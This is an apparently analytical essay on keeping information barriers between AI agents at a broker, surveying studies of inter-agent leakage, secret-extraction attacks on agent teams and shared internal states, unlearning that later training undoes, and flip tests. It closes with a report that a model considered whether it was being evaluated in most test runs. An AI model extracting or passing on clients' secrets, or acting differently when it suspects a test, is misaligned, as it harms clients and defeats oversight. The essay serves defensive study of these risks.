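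El Yagoubi and colleagues use a strict definition of a leak, and many of the facts they counted went to an agent with no reason to misuse them. If the broker's adviser tells the order session that a client is selling to pay for a divorce, the client loses some privacy but no money. The rates also depend heavily on the model and the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages leaked in 28.1 per cent of runs and Mistral Large's in 96.2 per cent. Still, all five models leaked more to other agents than to the user, so a broker that tests only what its assistant tells clients will underestimate how much crosses the information barrier.

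### Shared memory, tool requests and logs

Every run in *AgentLeak* that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the final answer. But shared memory makes a leak last longer, because later sessions can read a saved note.

El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool requests and logs on a sample of 100 tasks per model. The agents sent unneeded private facts to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of tasks. Private facts appeared in logs even more often, because the logs recorded the models' reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private facts reached a tool in 74 per cent of tasks and a log in 85 per cent. A broker needs full logs to investigate leaks, but it has to keep them with compliance staff above the wall, since a debugging log that every session can read is much like Virtu's open database.

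The researchers also built a filter that removed unneeded facts from messages and memory. On 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. In most of the lost tasks, the agents legitimately needed to share something.

### Which agents are connected

How much leaks also depends on which agents are connected. In *Topology Matters* (2025), Liu, Cao and colleagues gave one agent in a team a private document and had another try to extract its contents while pretending to need them for the team's task. Each agent received replies only from the agents it was connected to. With four agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 29.7 per cent of the private items when all the agents were connected to each other, and 17.5 per cent when they formed a tree.

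The attacker's distance from the agent holding the secret made a bigger difference. In a chain of six agents, an attacker next to that agent recovered 21.8 per cent of the items, compared with 1.3 per cent for an attacker at the far end. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds of conversation, so stopping a long conversation early would not have helped much.

The same experiment shows why a coordinator is a weak point. In a star network, all messages pass through one central agent, as they do in many commercial systems. When the central agent held the secret, an outer agent recovered 30.8 per cent of it. When an outer agent held the secret, the central agent recovered 26.0 per cent, and another outer agent recovered 12.8 per cent through the central agent.

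These differences between layouts are clearest for the leakier models. GPT-4o leaked less than 6 per cent in every layout, and the gaps between layouts were often no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Liu and colleagues also found that dates and places leaked most easily, and names and official identity numbers least. This is a problem for a client who needs to keep the date of a sale secret.

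Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied where secrets go in ordinary work, without a determined attacker. They reran 485 of the *AgentLeak* tasks with up to ten agents in different layouts. The share of tasks with any leak stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent, but the recipients changed. With no attacker, the secret reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3 per cent of tasks in a seven-agent star and 49.9 per cent in a seven-agent hierarchy. The highest figure, 52.2 per cent, came with an attack. The figure for the two-agent system was zero, but this is partly a matter of definition, because that system had no added agents and the researchers gave the added agents in larger systems no permission to see the secret. Still, the same conditions apply when a broker adds a market-commentary agent to a working system.

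The leak rate also depended on the software connecting the agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same model and tasks on eight frameworks, and the leak rate ranged from 43.4 per cent on AutoGen to 0.3 per cent on Google's ADK. In the hierarchy, a secret that needed at least one agent to relay it to a newcomer arrived in 2.8 per cent of runs on AutoGen and 60.3 per cent on LangGraph. This is probably because AutoGen's agents have to repeat a fact in each new message, and often drop it, while LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read. AutoGen isn't the safe choice either, because its overall leak rate was much worse.

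Leakage also varied between models, even recent ones. In the larger layouts on LangGraph, secrets reached newcomers in 57 to 66 per cent of tasks with GPT-5-mini and in 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's average was low because it passed on items like account numbers and dates of birth in less than 4 per cent of cases. It passed on confidential strategies, which resemble a client's plan to sell much more than account numbers do, in 27.6 per cent of cases, and internal notes in 36.4 per cent.

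### Sanitising for each recipient

Removing every sensitive fact from every message would also stop the client's order from arriving, so Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, a filter that detects private facts in a message and changes only those the recipient may not have. It can encrypt an account number into another number of the same format, replace a name with a pseudonym, or have a model rewrite a sentence.

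Without a filter, an agent could read 96.7 per cent of the facts that should have been kept from it. RECONS reduced this to 29.3 per cent. A filter that removed everything it detected reduced it to 28.3 per cent, but delivered only 20.5 per cent of the facts that recipients were entitled to, compared with 94.1 per cent for RECONS. This second comparison rests on 303 facts from ten tasks, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere.

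Of the remaining leaks, 95.5 per cent were facts that RECONS never detected. It missed sensitive statements in ordinary prose far more often than names or numbers, and 55.7 per cent of those statements stayed readable. If a filter doesn't detect a fact, it can't check whether the recipient is allowed to have it, so searching free text for secrets is a poor basis for an information barrier around clients' plans.

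### Leakage along a chain

In some systems, agents work in sequence, each adding something from its own private information. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much this reveals using mutual information, which is zero when nothing about a secret can be inferred from an output and rises as more can be inferred. On medical questions with Llama 7B, the average rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five.

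They also proved an upper limit on what the final output can reveal about all the secrets together. If agent *i* leaks at most εᵢ about its own secret, the limit for *N* agents is

ε₁ × 2^(N−1) + ε₂ × 2^(N−2) + … + ε_N

For five agents that each leak ε, this bound is 31ε, but the theorem assumes that the agents' secrets are independent, which allows a tighter bound of 5ε. An agent that receives a message can't pass on more about an earlier agent's secret than the message contained, so the total can't exceed the sum of the individual leaks. Leakage along a chain adds up, as it does with repeated hand-offs, but the theorem doesn't show that it doubles at every step.

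Asif and Mohammadi Amiri then trained the agents with a penalty for outputs that revealed their secrets. Mutual information fell to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, and success on ordinary questions fell by six percentage points in both cases. About 30 per cent of attempts to extract a secret from the five-agent chain still succeeded.

### Models that exchange internal states

All these defences depend on someone being able to read the messages. But researchers have begun to connect agents without text, by copying one model's internal data into another. As a model reads each word, it stores many numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the word again. A second model that receives these numbers can continue where the first stopped. This saves computing and preserves detail that a written summary would lose.

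It also sends the recipient a trace of everything in the sender's context, in a form that compliance officers can't read. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to reconstruct private inputs from the shared data. Its attacks succeeded 87.1 per cent of the time with four agents running on Qwen3 4B. Training the agents to reveal less in their text lowered the rate only to 84.5 per cent, because the attacks used the shared data rather than the text. Adding random noise lowered it to 33.2 per cent but also reduced the agents' helpfulness score from 0.78 to 0.29.

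LCGuard transforms the data before sending it. The transformation is trained against a model that keeps learning to reconstruct the secrets, and it learns to defeat that model while preserving what the task needs. Attacks then succeeded 21.6 per cent of the time, and helpfulness fell only to 0.71. That is a good result for a research method, but a wall that fails about one time in five is weak. A stronger attacker than the ones Asif and colleagues trained might succeed more often. Until someone can put a firm limit on what such data reveal, a broker should share them only between sessions on the same side of the wall.

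### Minimum-necessary messages

The alternative to searching messages for secrets is to decide in advance what a message may contain. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum-necessary communication. In its example, an agent knows why someone can't attend a meeting. The coordinator needs only a time that works, and even a list of busy hours could hint at medical appointments, so the agent sends only one available time.

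Each message comes with a contract. For the client's sale of 200,000 shares, the broker could fill one in like this.

| Term of the contract | Setting for the client's sale |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Place this order |
| Recipient | The session that places clients' orders |
| Permitted fields | Share, buy or sell, quantity, lowest price, deadline |
| Lifetime | Until the order is complete or the deadline passes |
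| Permitted onward destinations | The exchange and the compliance log |
| May the recipient save it to memory? | No |

The application's developer lists the possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare receipt. Software discards those that break the contract or don't give the recipient enough information to do its job, then picks the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. A monitor checks the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and expiry date before delivery, and again when anyone tries to forward the message, save it or read it back from memory. As with label tracking, anything an agent derives from the message inherits its terms, which the agent can tighten but not loosen.

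Xu and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks with each of three small open models. To measure leakage, they had five automated attackers guess the secret, first from the final result alone and then from the result plus all the internal messages. The attacker's gain below is the largest improvement in accuracy that any of the five got from seeing those messages.

| What the agents shared | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
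|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| Messages rewritten to remove secrets, no contract | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| Minimum-necessary messages | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| The same, with a limit on total risk | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| The same, with a limit and a trusted intermediary | 37.8% | 1.7 |

Surprisingly, agents did better with less information. The most likely explanation is that long messages confuse small models, since agents restricted to short receipts also did well, completing 52.8 per cent. I don't expect a stronger model to gain as much.

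Limiting what agents share lowers completion rates when a task can't succeed without some private evidence. On 400 such tasks, agents that shared everything completed 86.5 per cent, while agents that sent only the minimum necessary completed 68.4 per cent. The limit also cut the share of cases that exposed forbidden information from 58.4 to 4.2 per cent. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the client, but a broker can hardly leave nearly one order in three unplaced. Filling in an order form is easier, though, because the broker knows beforehand which fields it needs.

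The contract matters even when the text is already short. Xu and colleagues gave different systems an identical message, then tried to forward, log and store it, and to retrieve it after it had expired. Rewriting the text alone did not prevent this reuse, and 99.9 per cent of the forbidden attempts succeeded. With contracts, 0.4 per cent succeeded, and 99.6 per cent of legitimate deliveries still arrived.

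It also helps to let ordinary code write the message. In a test of 50 tasks, agents that wrote their own minimum-necessary messages completed 64 per cent, and most failures came from miscopied values or wrong formatting. When code assembled the messages from the permitted fields, the agents completed all 50. Using code also prevents the adviser from slipping a hint into its choice of words. The adviser could still use an odd quantity or deadline as a signal, which is a reason to round whatever the client doesn't mind rounding.

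Secrets can leak by inference as well as by direct disclosure, though the evidence conflicts. Ogundoyin and Ikram searched 179,098 messages and combinations of messages for cases where an agent could work out a private fact that nobody had disclosed, and confirmed none. Xu and colleagues' attackers did learn something from indirect clues, and removing the sensitive words did not stop them. The results probably differ because the first study looked for an exact fact, such as a salary, while the second let attackers guess among categories. A correct guess of that kind would be enough for a front-runner, who only needs to know whether a trade is a buy or a sell.

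### Refusals and timing

A limit on total risk directly addresses leaks that add up across hand-offs. The software keeps a running estimate of how much the messages so far have revealed, and refuses any message that would exceed the limit. In a separate test with different limits, the tightest held the attacker's gain to 1.2 points, with 42.1 per cent of tasks completed. A limit ten times looser allowed a gain of 4.8 points, with 56.7 per cent completed.

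But a refusal can also leak information, because a session that suddenly gets no answer about one company can guess that there is something to hide, as Citigroup's trader might have during his cigarette break. One of the five attackers in the tests of minimum-necessary messages watched for refusals, failures and exhausted limits, so the gains in the table account for those signals but not for timing, which none of these studies measured.

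The timing of a hand-off can leak a lot of information. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so a hand-off that may arrive in any one of them can carry up to 8.6 bits through its timing alone, enough to encode five recommendations to buy, hold or sell. If the adviser may send hand-offs at only four fixed times, the maximum falls to 2 bits. Sending a message at all four times, and leaving it empty when there is nothing to report, removes the timing signal, provided that outsiders can't tell an empty message from a full one. However, waiting for a fixed time could cost the client more than the leak would if the price is moving quickly.

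Refusals are easier to fix at the source, because a coordinator that has never seen clients' plans can't reveal them by blocking a trade.

### Coordinators that read less

A coordinator can do most of its work without seeing any secrets. It has to know which session acts next, but not why the client is selling. In the broker's assistant, ordinary code could deliver every completed order form from the adviser to the order session, without any model reading it on the way. The broker's trading session could have its own coordinator that shares no memory or messages with the first. If a coordinator has to be a model, the software can hide the form from it in a variable, as FIDES does.

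None of these designs works when a decision depends on facts from both sides, such as when the broker offers to buy the client's 200,000 shares itself. Xu and colleagues add a trusted intermediary that does the private calculation and returns only a receipt or an error code. Combined with the limit on total risk, the intermediary raised completion from 68.4 to 80.4 per cent and cut exposure from 4.2 to 1.6 per cent on the tasks that needed private evidence. It made results worse on the ordinary tasks, because the coordinator often couldn't fit a bare receipt into its plan.

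The intermediary sits above the wall, like a bank's risk managers, and someone has to trust it. But it is much easier to check than a coordinator that reads everything and can write anything, because it has one job and a short list of possible answers. For the broker, the answer would have to be a price. If the intermediary can choose among 500 prices, each offer carries up to 9 bits about the client's order and the broker's holdings, and a client who asks for a new quote every hour will gradually learn what the broker owns.

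## Two roles, one trained model

Order forms and filters control what the two roles send each other, but not what they already share. If the adviser and the trader in the broker's assistant run on the same weights, both contain everything training put into those weights. How much this weakens the barrier depends on where the secret is.

### When only one role's context holds the secret

Suppose a client tells the adviser about a plan to sell 200,000 shares. The plan is in the adviser's context, but answering the client doesn't change the model's weights. A trading session that starts on the same weights a second later has no information about the plan, provided the broker has kept the two roles' contexts, memory and logins separate.

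However, two copies of a model tend to reason alike. If a public filing shows that a fund has to sell part of a holding by the end of the month, both copies may conclude that the price will fall. A trader that sells because of the filing hasn't misused confidential information, even if one of the adviser's clients has the same idea. The trade could still look suspicious, and the broker would need a record of the trading session's context to show what prompted it.

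A shared model also makes the advice predictable. Suppose a company issues a profit warning, and the broker's trading session describes 1,000 invented shareholders to a copy of the adviser. If the copy tells 800 of them to sell, the broker can expect many real clients to sell soon and can sell before they do, without any client's secret crossing the barrier. A human trader can guess what the bank's analysts will recommend, but can't question copies of them a thousand times beforehand. Running the trader on a different model would not help much if the trading desk could still question the adviser, so the broker would have to bar the desk from accessing the adviser and its instructions.

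The two roles also share any preference for the broker that the model learned in training. Using two models wouldn't remove that preference if the broker rewards both models for revenue.

### When the weights hold the secret

The situation changes if the broker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the broker's own data. If that data includes both clients' conversations and the trading desk's records, both influence the weights used in every session. The trading session can then draw on a client's plan without opening a forbidden file, so a login check won't prevent this and the record of the session's context won't show it.

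*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) warns that models can memorise private training examples and repeat them in reply to harmless questions. Long word-for-word repetition seems to be uncommon. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data and had it continue each one ten times. The model reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had not trained on them. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained, with 100 passes through a small dataset, reproduced 60 per cent.

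The low rate should reassure a broker only a little, because the test counted near copies of long passages and a trader doesn't need a client's exact words. If a model has learned to expect a certain pension fund to sell in December, that expectation could influence its trades without ever appearing in an answer.

The broker could reduce the risk by waiting several months before training on clients' conversations, since a plan to sell this week is of little use next quarter. The delay wouldn't protect information about a merger that takes a year to complete, or about a fund's lasting habits. That information is safe only if the broker never uses it to train the model behind the trading role.

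### Facts that no document states

A model may learn a secret even if every document that mentions it is deleted from the training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between real cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The real cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the place, and no document identified it. The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, with none of the distances in the context. The model's answers fitted Paris far more often than a baseline based on the other invented names would predict. In other tests, models worked out how biased a coin was from single flips, and wrote out a function's definition from examples of its inputs and outputs.

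GPT-3.5 needed about 5,000 training examples for each city, and it failed to learn some of the functions. A bank's files wouldn't contain thousands of neat measurements related to a secret merger. But GPT-3.5 is very old, and GPT-4 did better on every task the researchers gave to both, so the result is a poor guide to the limits of current models.

Later studies found related abilities. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure, without having been trained to describe it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they receive later. A trading agent could similarly combine clues in its weights with clues in its current context.

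A model can also infer a secret from clues that are all in its context. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy involves more than memorisation, lists cases where a model deduces a sensitive fact from innocuous material. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a version in which several agents each give a harmless answer, but the answers together reveal something that none of the agents disclosed. Suppose a bank's trading agent may read room bookings and travel expenses. The takeover team has a room all weekend, two of its members have flown to Leeds, and only one listed company in Leeds has a share price low enough to attract a bidder. The agent can then make a good guess at the target without opening any deal files.

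In the Citigroup case, the judge accepted that an inference drawn from a hint can count as inside information, so a bank can't assume a conclusion is harmless just because each clue behind it was permitted. Checking requests one at a time doesn't help much. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak least well. The bank has to consider together all the information the trading agent can read, including clues it can't withhold, such as the share price.

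### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can also transmit a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model was told to love owls and to write sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, came to prefer owls as well.

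Blank's team proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers would then learn the same shift, which would change its animal preferences. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

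Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it in Qwen 2.5 only when training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, and not when training all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4 per cent of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without them. Before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent.

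Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. They also found it between unrelated models, though it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and their preference for it typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between models with different architectures, 14 per cent did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. But using unrelated models gave little protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train one model from another.

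Suppose the broker tells its adviser to favour the broker's own funds, and later trains a new trading model on the adviser's order forms after deleting the names of clients and funds. The new model might acquire the preference from the remaining numbers, but it is much less likely to acquire a particular client's plan. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, and if Blank's team is right, a general preference passes to the new model because a single shift can represent it. The details of a client's plan, such as a quantity, a date and a company's name, would be harder to represent that way.

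Subliminal learning is therefore more of a problem for an auditor than for the barrier itself, because an auditor who searches the training data for signs of favouritism may find only numbers. Examining the model may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without using the training data.

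### Keeping the other side's data out of the weights

The possible remedies differ mainly in whether the secret ever reaches the weights that the other role uses.

| Remedy | Why the other role lacks the secret | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, separate contexts | Nobody trains the model on secrets | The model can't learn from private data | Someone trains on them anyway |
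| Separately trained models | Each model trains on one side's data | More models to train and run | Someone puts a file on the wrong side |
| Removable modules | The software leaves out the module that trained on the secret | A larger model to run | Someone puts a file on the wrong side |
| Confinement during training | Training steers the secret into a part that the software switches off | A special training run | Some of it settles elsewhere |
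| Unlearning | Further training suppresses the secret | Some loss of general ability | Later training brings it back |

*GenAI on Wall Street* (Shen, 2025) describes the kind of accident these remedies are meant to prevent. A sales trader asks a bank's internal assistant to summarise the bank's recent activity in a share. The assistant reports the trading volume, then adds that the mergers team expects to sign a takeover of the company next Wednesday. Shen recommends giving each division its own version of the assistant, with access only to that division's files. This would keep the takeover out of the context of the trader's assistant. But the versions could still run on the same weights, so separating file access isn't enough if the bank fine-tunes one model on both divisions' files.

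Separately trained models solve that problem. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls them a gold standard, because it is hard to extract knowledge that was never in the training data. However, they take more computing to train. The paper's main experiment needed five versions of a model, one with only general knowledge and four that each added a specialist field, such as virology. Training the five separately took five times as much computing as training one.

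A broker can avoid most of this cost because it would normally start from a model that someone else has trained. It could fine-tune one adapter on clients' conversations and another on the trading desk's records, then load only the relevant adapter for each role. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, adapters on a shared base model performed about as well as separately trained models, with the computing needed for a single training run. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) mentions AdapterSwap, a system that gives each access level its own adapter. Roland and colleagues found that performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once, which would matter for a risk manager who needs information from both sides.

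FlexOlmo uses larger modules. Each owner of private data receives a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains a new module on that data. Software then joins the modules into one model and can leave any of them out. Because no other part of the model trained on an owner's data, leaving out that owner's module removes the data's influence. When Shi and colleagues left out a module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

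The full version, with seven such modules, averaged 52.4 on a set of 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. It took more computing to run, using 20 billion weights at a time instead of 7 billion. A smaller version scored 47.8 on a different set of tests, while a conventional model trained on all the same data, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5. The separation therefore reduced performance somewhat, though both kinds of model did much better than one with no private data.

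These guarantees depend on correct sorting. If an adviser forwards a client's plan to a folder that the broker uses to train the trading module, the module learns from it as it would from any other file.

### Confining knowledge that nobody has labelled

Firms often can't say which of their emails contain a secret, so some researchers have looked for methods that tolerate labelling errors. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a small model for biology. Training examples labelled "biology" could change only that part, which the researchers switched off after training. Unlabelled examples could change any part, but once the reserved part had begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text changed mainly that part too.

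Roland and colleagues tested a similar method with only half of the data labelled. They measured what the model could still do in the fields they had tried to remove, as a share of the training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. Their method left 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for both filtering and adapters. (Even perfect filtering leaves a good deal, because general text teaches a model to predict much of what a specialist text will say.)

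Shilov's team estimates that its method makes general training 6 per cent less efficient, a modest loss. But both methods apply while a model is being trained from scratch, so a broker that rents or downloads a finished model would have to ask the developer to use them. The experiments also measured average performance across a whole field, whereas an information barrier often has to keep out a single fact, which a model can hold even if it is poor at biology on average.

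### Removing knowledge afterwards

If a secret is already in the weights, the broker can try unlearning, which means training the model further to suppress it. The evidence that this lasts is poor. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a study which found that current methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which retraining recovered more than 88 per cent of what leading methods had supposedly removed.

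This can happen without an attack on the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from three recent models, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning on material that excluded the life sciences. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. RMU is a standard unlearning method. REX, the team's own method, moves the knowledge into added modules and then deletes them.

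| Model | Method | Before removal | After removal | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | RMU | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | REX | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | RMU | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Intern-S2 | REX | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | RMU | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 | REX | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

A broker that used RMU and then updated its assistant as usual could restore much of what it had removed without noticing. REX did far better, but the comparison favours it because Jin and colleagues reattached the added modules during the fine-tuning. The modules absorbed most of the returning knowledge, and they removed them again at the end. A broker that does all its own updates could copy this procedure. The figures don't show how much of the removed knowledge a model would regain if someone fine-tuned it without the modules attached.

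Some newer methods may be harder to undo. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method resisted three attempts to detect or recover removed knowledge, including specially designed prompts and storing the weights at lower precision. None of the three involved further training, which undid the removal in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

Discarding the affected weights is usually safer than repairing them. If a client's plan is in the trading role's adapter, the broker can delete the adapter and train a new one without the plan, leaving the base model untouched. If the broker has fine-tuned the whole model, it has to go back to a copy saved before the plan went in and repeat every later update, including any that used text written by the contaminated model.

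## Testing whether a barrier holds

A broker that has separated its sessions, reduced its messages to a form and deleted a contaminated adapter still has to test whether its barrier works. That could mean that the barrier exists, that no fact crossed it, or that no client was harmed, and evidence for one of these claims may be weak evidence for the others. German banks had barriers, yet their traders did better when the lending staff had news. The session that places a client's order can learn about the divorce behind it without anyone losing money. A client can also lose money when no fact has crossed, if training has taught the adviser to prefer the broker's funds.

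Policies, logins and data labels are evidence that a barrier exists. With banks, there is often no other evidence, because regulators can inspect a firm's procedures but, as Tuch observes, can do little afterwards to establish whether the barrier held. Verizon hired JP Morgan in early 2007 to advise on buying Rural Cellular. The bank owned no shares in Rural Cellular at the time, but its traders bought some while its advisers worked on the secret deal, and the price jumped 34 per cent when Verizon announced it in July. The bank said its barrier had kept the news from the traders. Someone may have tipped them off, or they may have been skilful or lucky, and nobody could rerun the spring of 2007 without the deal to see whether they would have bought anyway.

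### The flip test

An AI agent can repeat its morning. A flip test runs the same situation with only the secret changed and checks whether anything changes on the other side of the barrier, which makes it a practical form of noninterference. For the broker's assistant it has four steps:

1. Choose the secret. In one version the client plans to sell 200,000 shares, and in the other the client plans to keep them.
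2. Fix everything else, including the model, its instructions, the news, the prices and the other clients' messages.
3. Run both versions many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.
4. Compare what the broker's trading session does: whether it sells the share, how much and when.

The choice of what replaces the private fact matters. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of shopping tasks that differed only in the shopper's private circumstances. About half of the replacements were ordinary facts, and the rest were sensitive facts of another kind. The broker could likewise compare a plan to sell with no plan and with a plan to buy.

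Holding everything else constant is difficult because a real sale pushes the price down, and the trading session may legitimately react to the price. The test therefore has to use recorded prices or stop before the client's order reaches the market. For the session that places the order, both versions must contain the same order and differ only in the client's reasons. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) automates a check of this kind, using software to verify that the secret differs between the two versions while the available actions, their costs and the results of any permitted enquiry stay the same.

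Runs will differ somewhat even if nothing leaks. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) therefore measures a "floor", the amount by which plain reruns differ, and requires statistical evidence before calling a difference a violation. It also reports cases where one run reaches a result and the other doesn't. The broker should report these cases too, since a secret that makes the trading session refuse or crash has still affected it.

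If the broker can make the model repeat its random choices exactly, one pair of runs may be enough to reveal a violation. *CascadeLedger* (2026) keeps the request, settings and random seed the same and changes one hidden item at a time. Any difference in the agent's actions before it has properly received that item counts as a violation, even if the log records no access to it. This test can reveal a route across the barrier that the broker's engineers didn't know about.

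A simpler test is to plant an odd phrase in the client's file and search for it on the other side, but this can pass a system that has no barrier. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) planted random strings and absurd claims in an earlier role's private text, and a later role never repeated them, whether or not a barrier hid that text. The paper also changed the private text and measured the effect on the later role's output. The rate of influence was 54.4 per cent without the barrier and 13.6 per cent with it.

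Using a second model to judge whether the agent disclosed anything works better, but He and colleagues found that this also misses a lot. Their shopping agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and an observer model tried to guess from the shop's side which of two versions it was watching. The observer was right 78 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. In sessions where the judge had found no disclosure, the observer was still right about 62 per cent of the time, because the agent had turned private facts into vague phrases such as "going through a personal transition". When the researchers trained the agent to pass the judge's check, the rate of disclosures the judge flagged soon fell to 2 per cent, but for a while the observer was still right 66 to 94 per cent of the time.

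The broker could use an observer in the same way, by showing it the trading session's actions and asking whether the client planned to sell. The broker then doesn't need to decide in advance what a leak would look like. But the observer's score is only a lower bound on the leak, as He and colleagues acknowledge, since a better observer might notice more.

A flip test measures whether a fact influenced a session, which is slightly different from whether the fact crossed the barrier. A trading session could receive the client's plan, ignore it and still pass. Awareness may be enough for liability under Rule 10b5-1, so the broker also has to check the session's recorded context for the plan.

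### How many runs it takes

Suppose the trading session sells the share in half of the runs where the client has no plan to sell. The broker wants to know whether the client's plan raises that rate. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing leaks, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). The number of runs for each version is then roughly

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

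where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them.

| Change in how often the session sells | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 390 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,570 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |

Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many runs. If 1,570 runs of each version produce identical rates, the true difference could still be about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. If an agent makes a million such decisions, up to 35,000 sales could depend on a client's secret.

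Some leaks are unmistakable in a single run, for example when the client's plan turns up in the trading session's context. The broker can count these, but a count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate were 1 per cent, or 10,000 leaks in a million decisions, 300 runs would all be clean with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 300 clean runs can't comfortably rule out that rate. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to 100 leaks in a million, the broker would need 30,000 clean runs. Most leaks might do no harm, but a front-runner could profit from learning about only a few large orders.

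The broker should also test many different conversations, because models' willingness to trade on a tip has depended on details as trivial as the employer's name. It would learn more about the agent by running 1,570 different conversations, each once in both versions, than by repeating one client's conversation 1,570 times, which would give a precise result for that conversation only.

### Secrets nobody varied, and slow leaks

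A test can detect leaks only of the secrets it varies. If the broker varies clients' plans to sell but never their wealth, it won't find out that the trading session responds to wealth. A leak may also depend on the secret in combination with something else, such as the broker's own holdings. The German banks' pattern was strongest where a bank's existing position stood to lose from the coming news, and a test that always gave the broker an empty account would miss a similar pattern.

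Leaks that build up slowly are also hard to test for because most tests start each run with a clean memory, whereas a working agent may have been collecting notes for months. He and colleagues proved a limit on how well an observer can do over several independent sessions, and this limit rises with the square root of the number of sessions. For an agent they had trained to hide private facts, the observer's accuracy rose from about 52 per cent after one session to 55 after eight. But sessions that share a memory aren't independent, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The broker would have to replay months of sessions in both versions and compare the last day.

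If the secret is in the model's weights, even that won't help, because both versions run on the same weights. A proper flip test would need two trained models, one with the client's conversations in its training data and one without.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In 96 per cent of the runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

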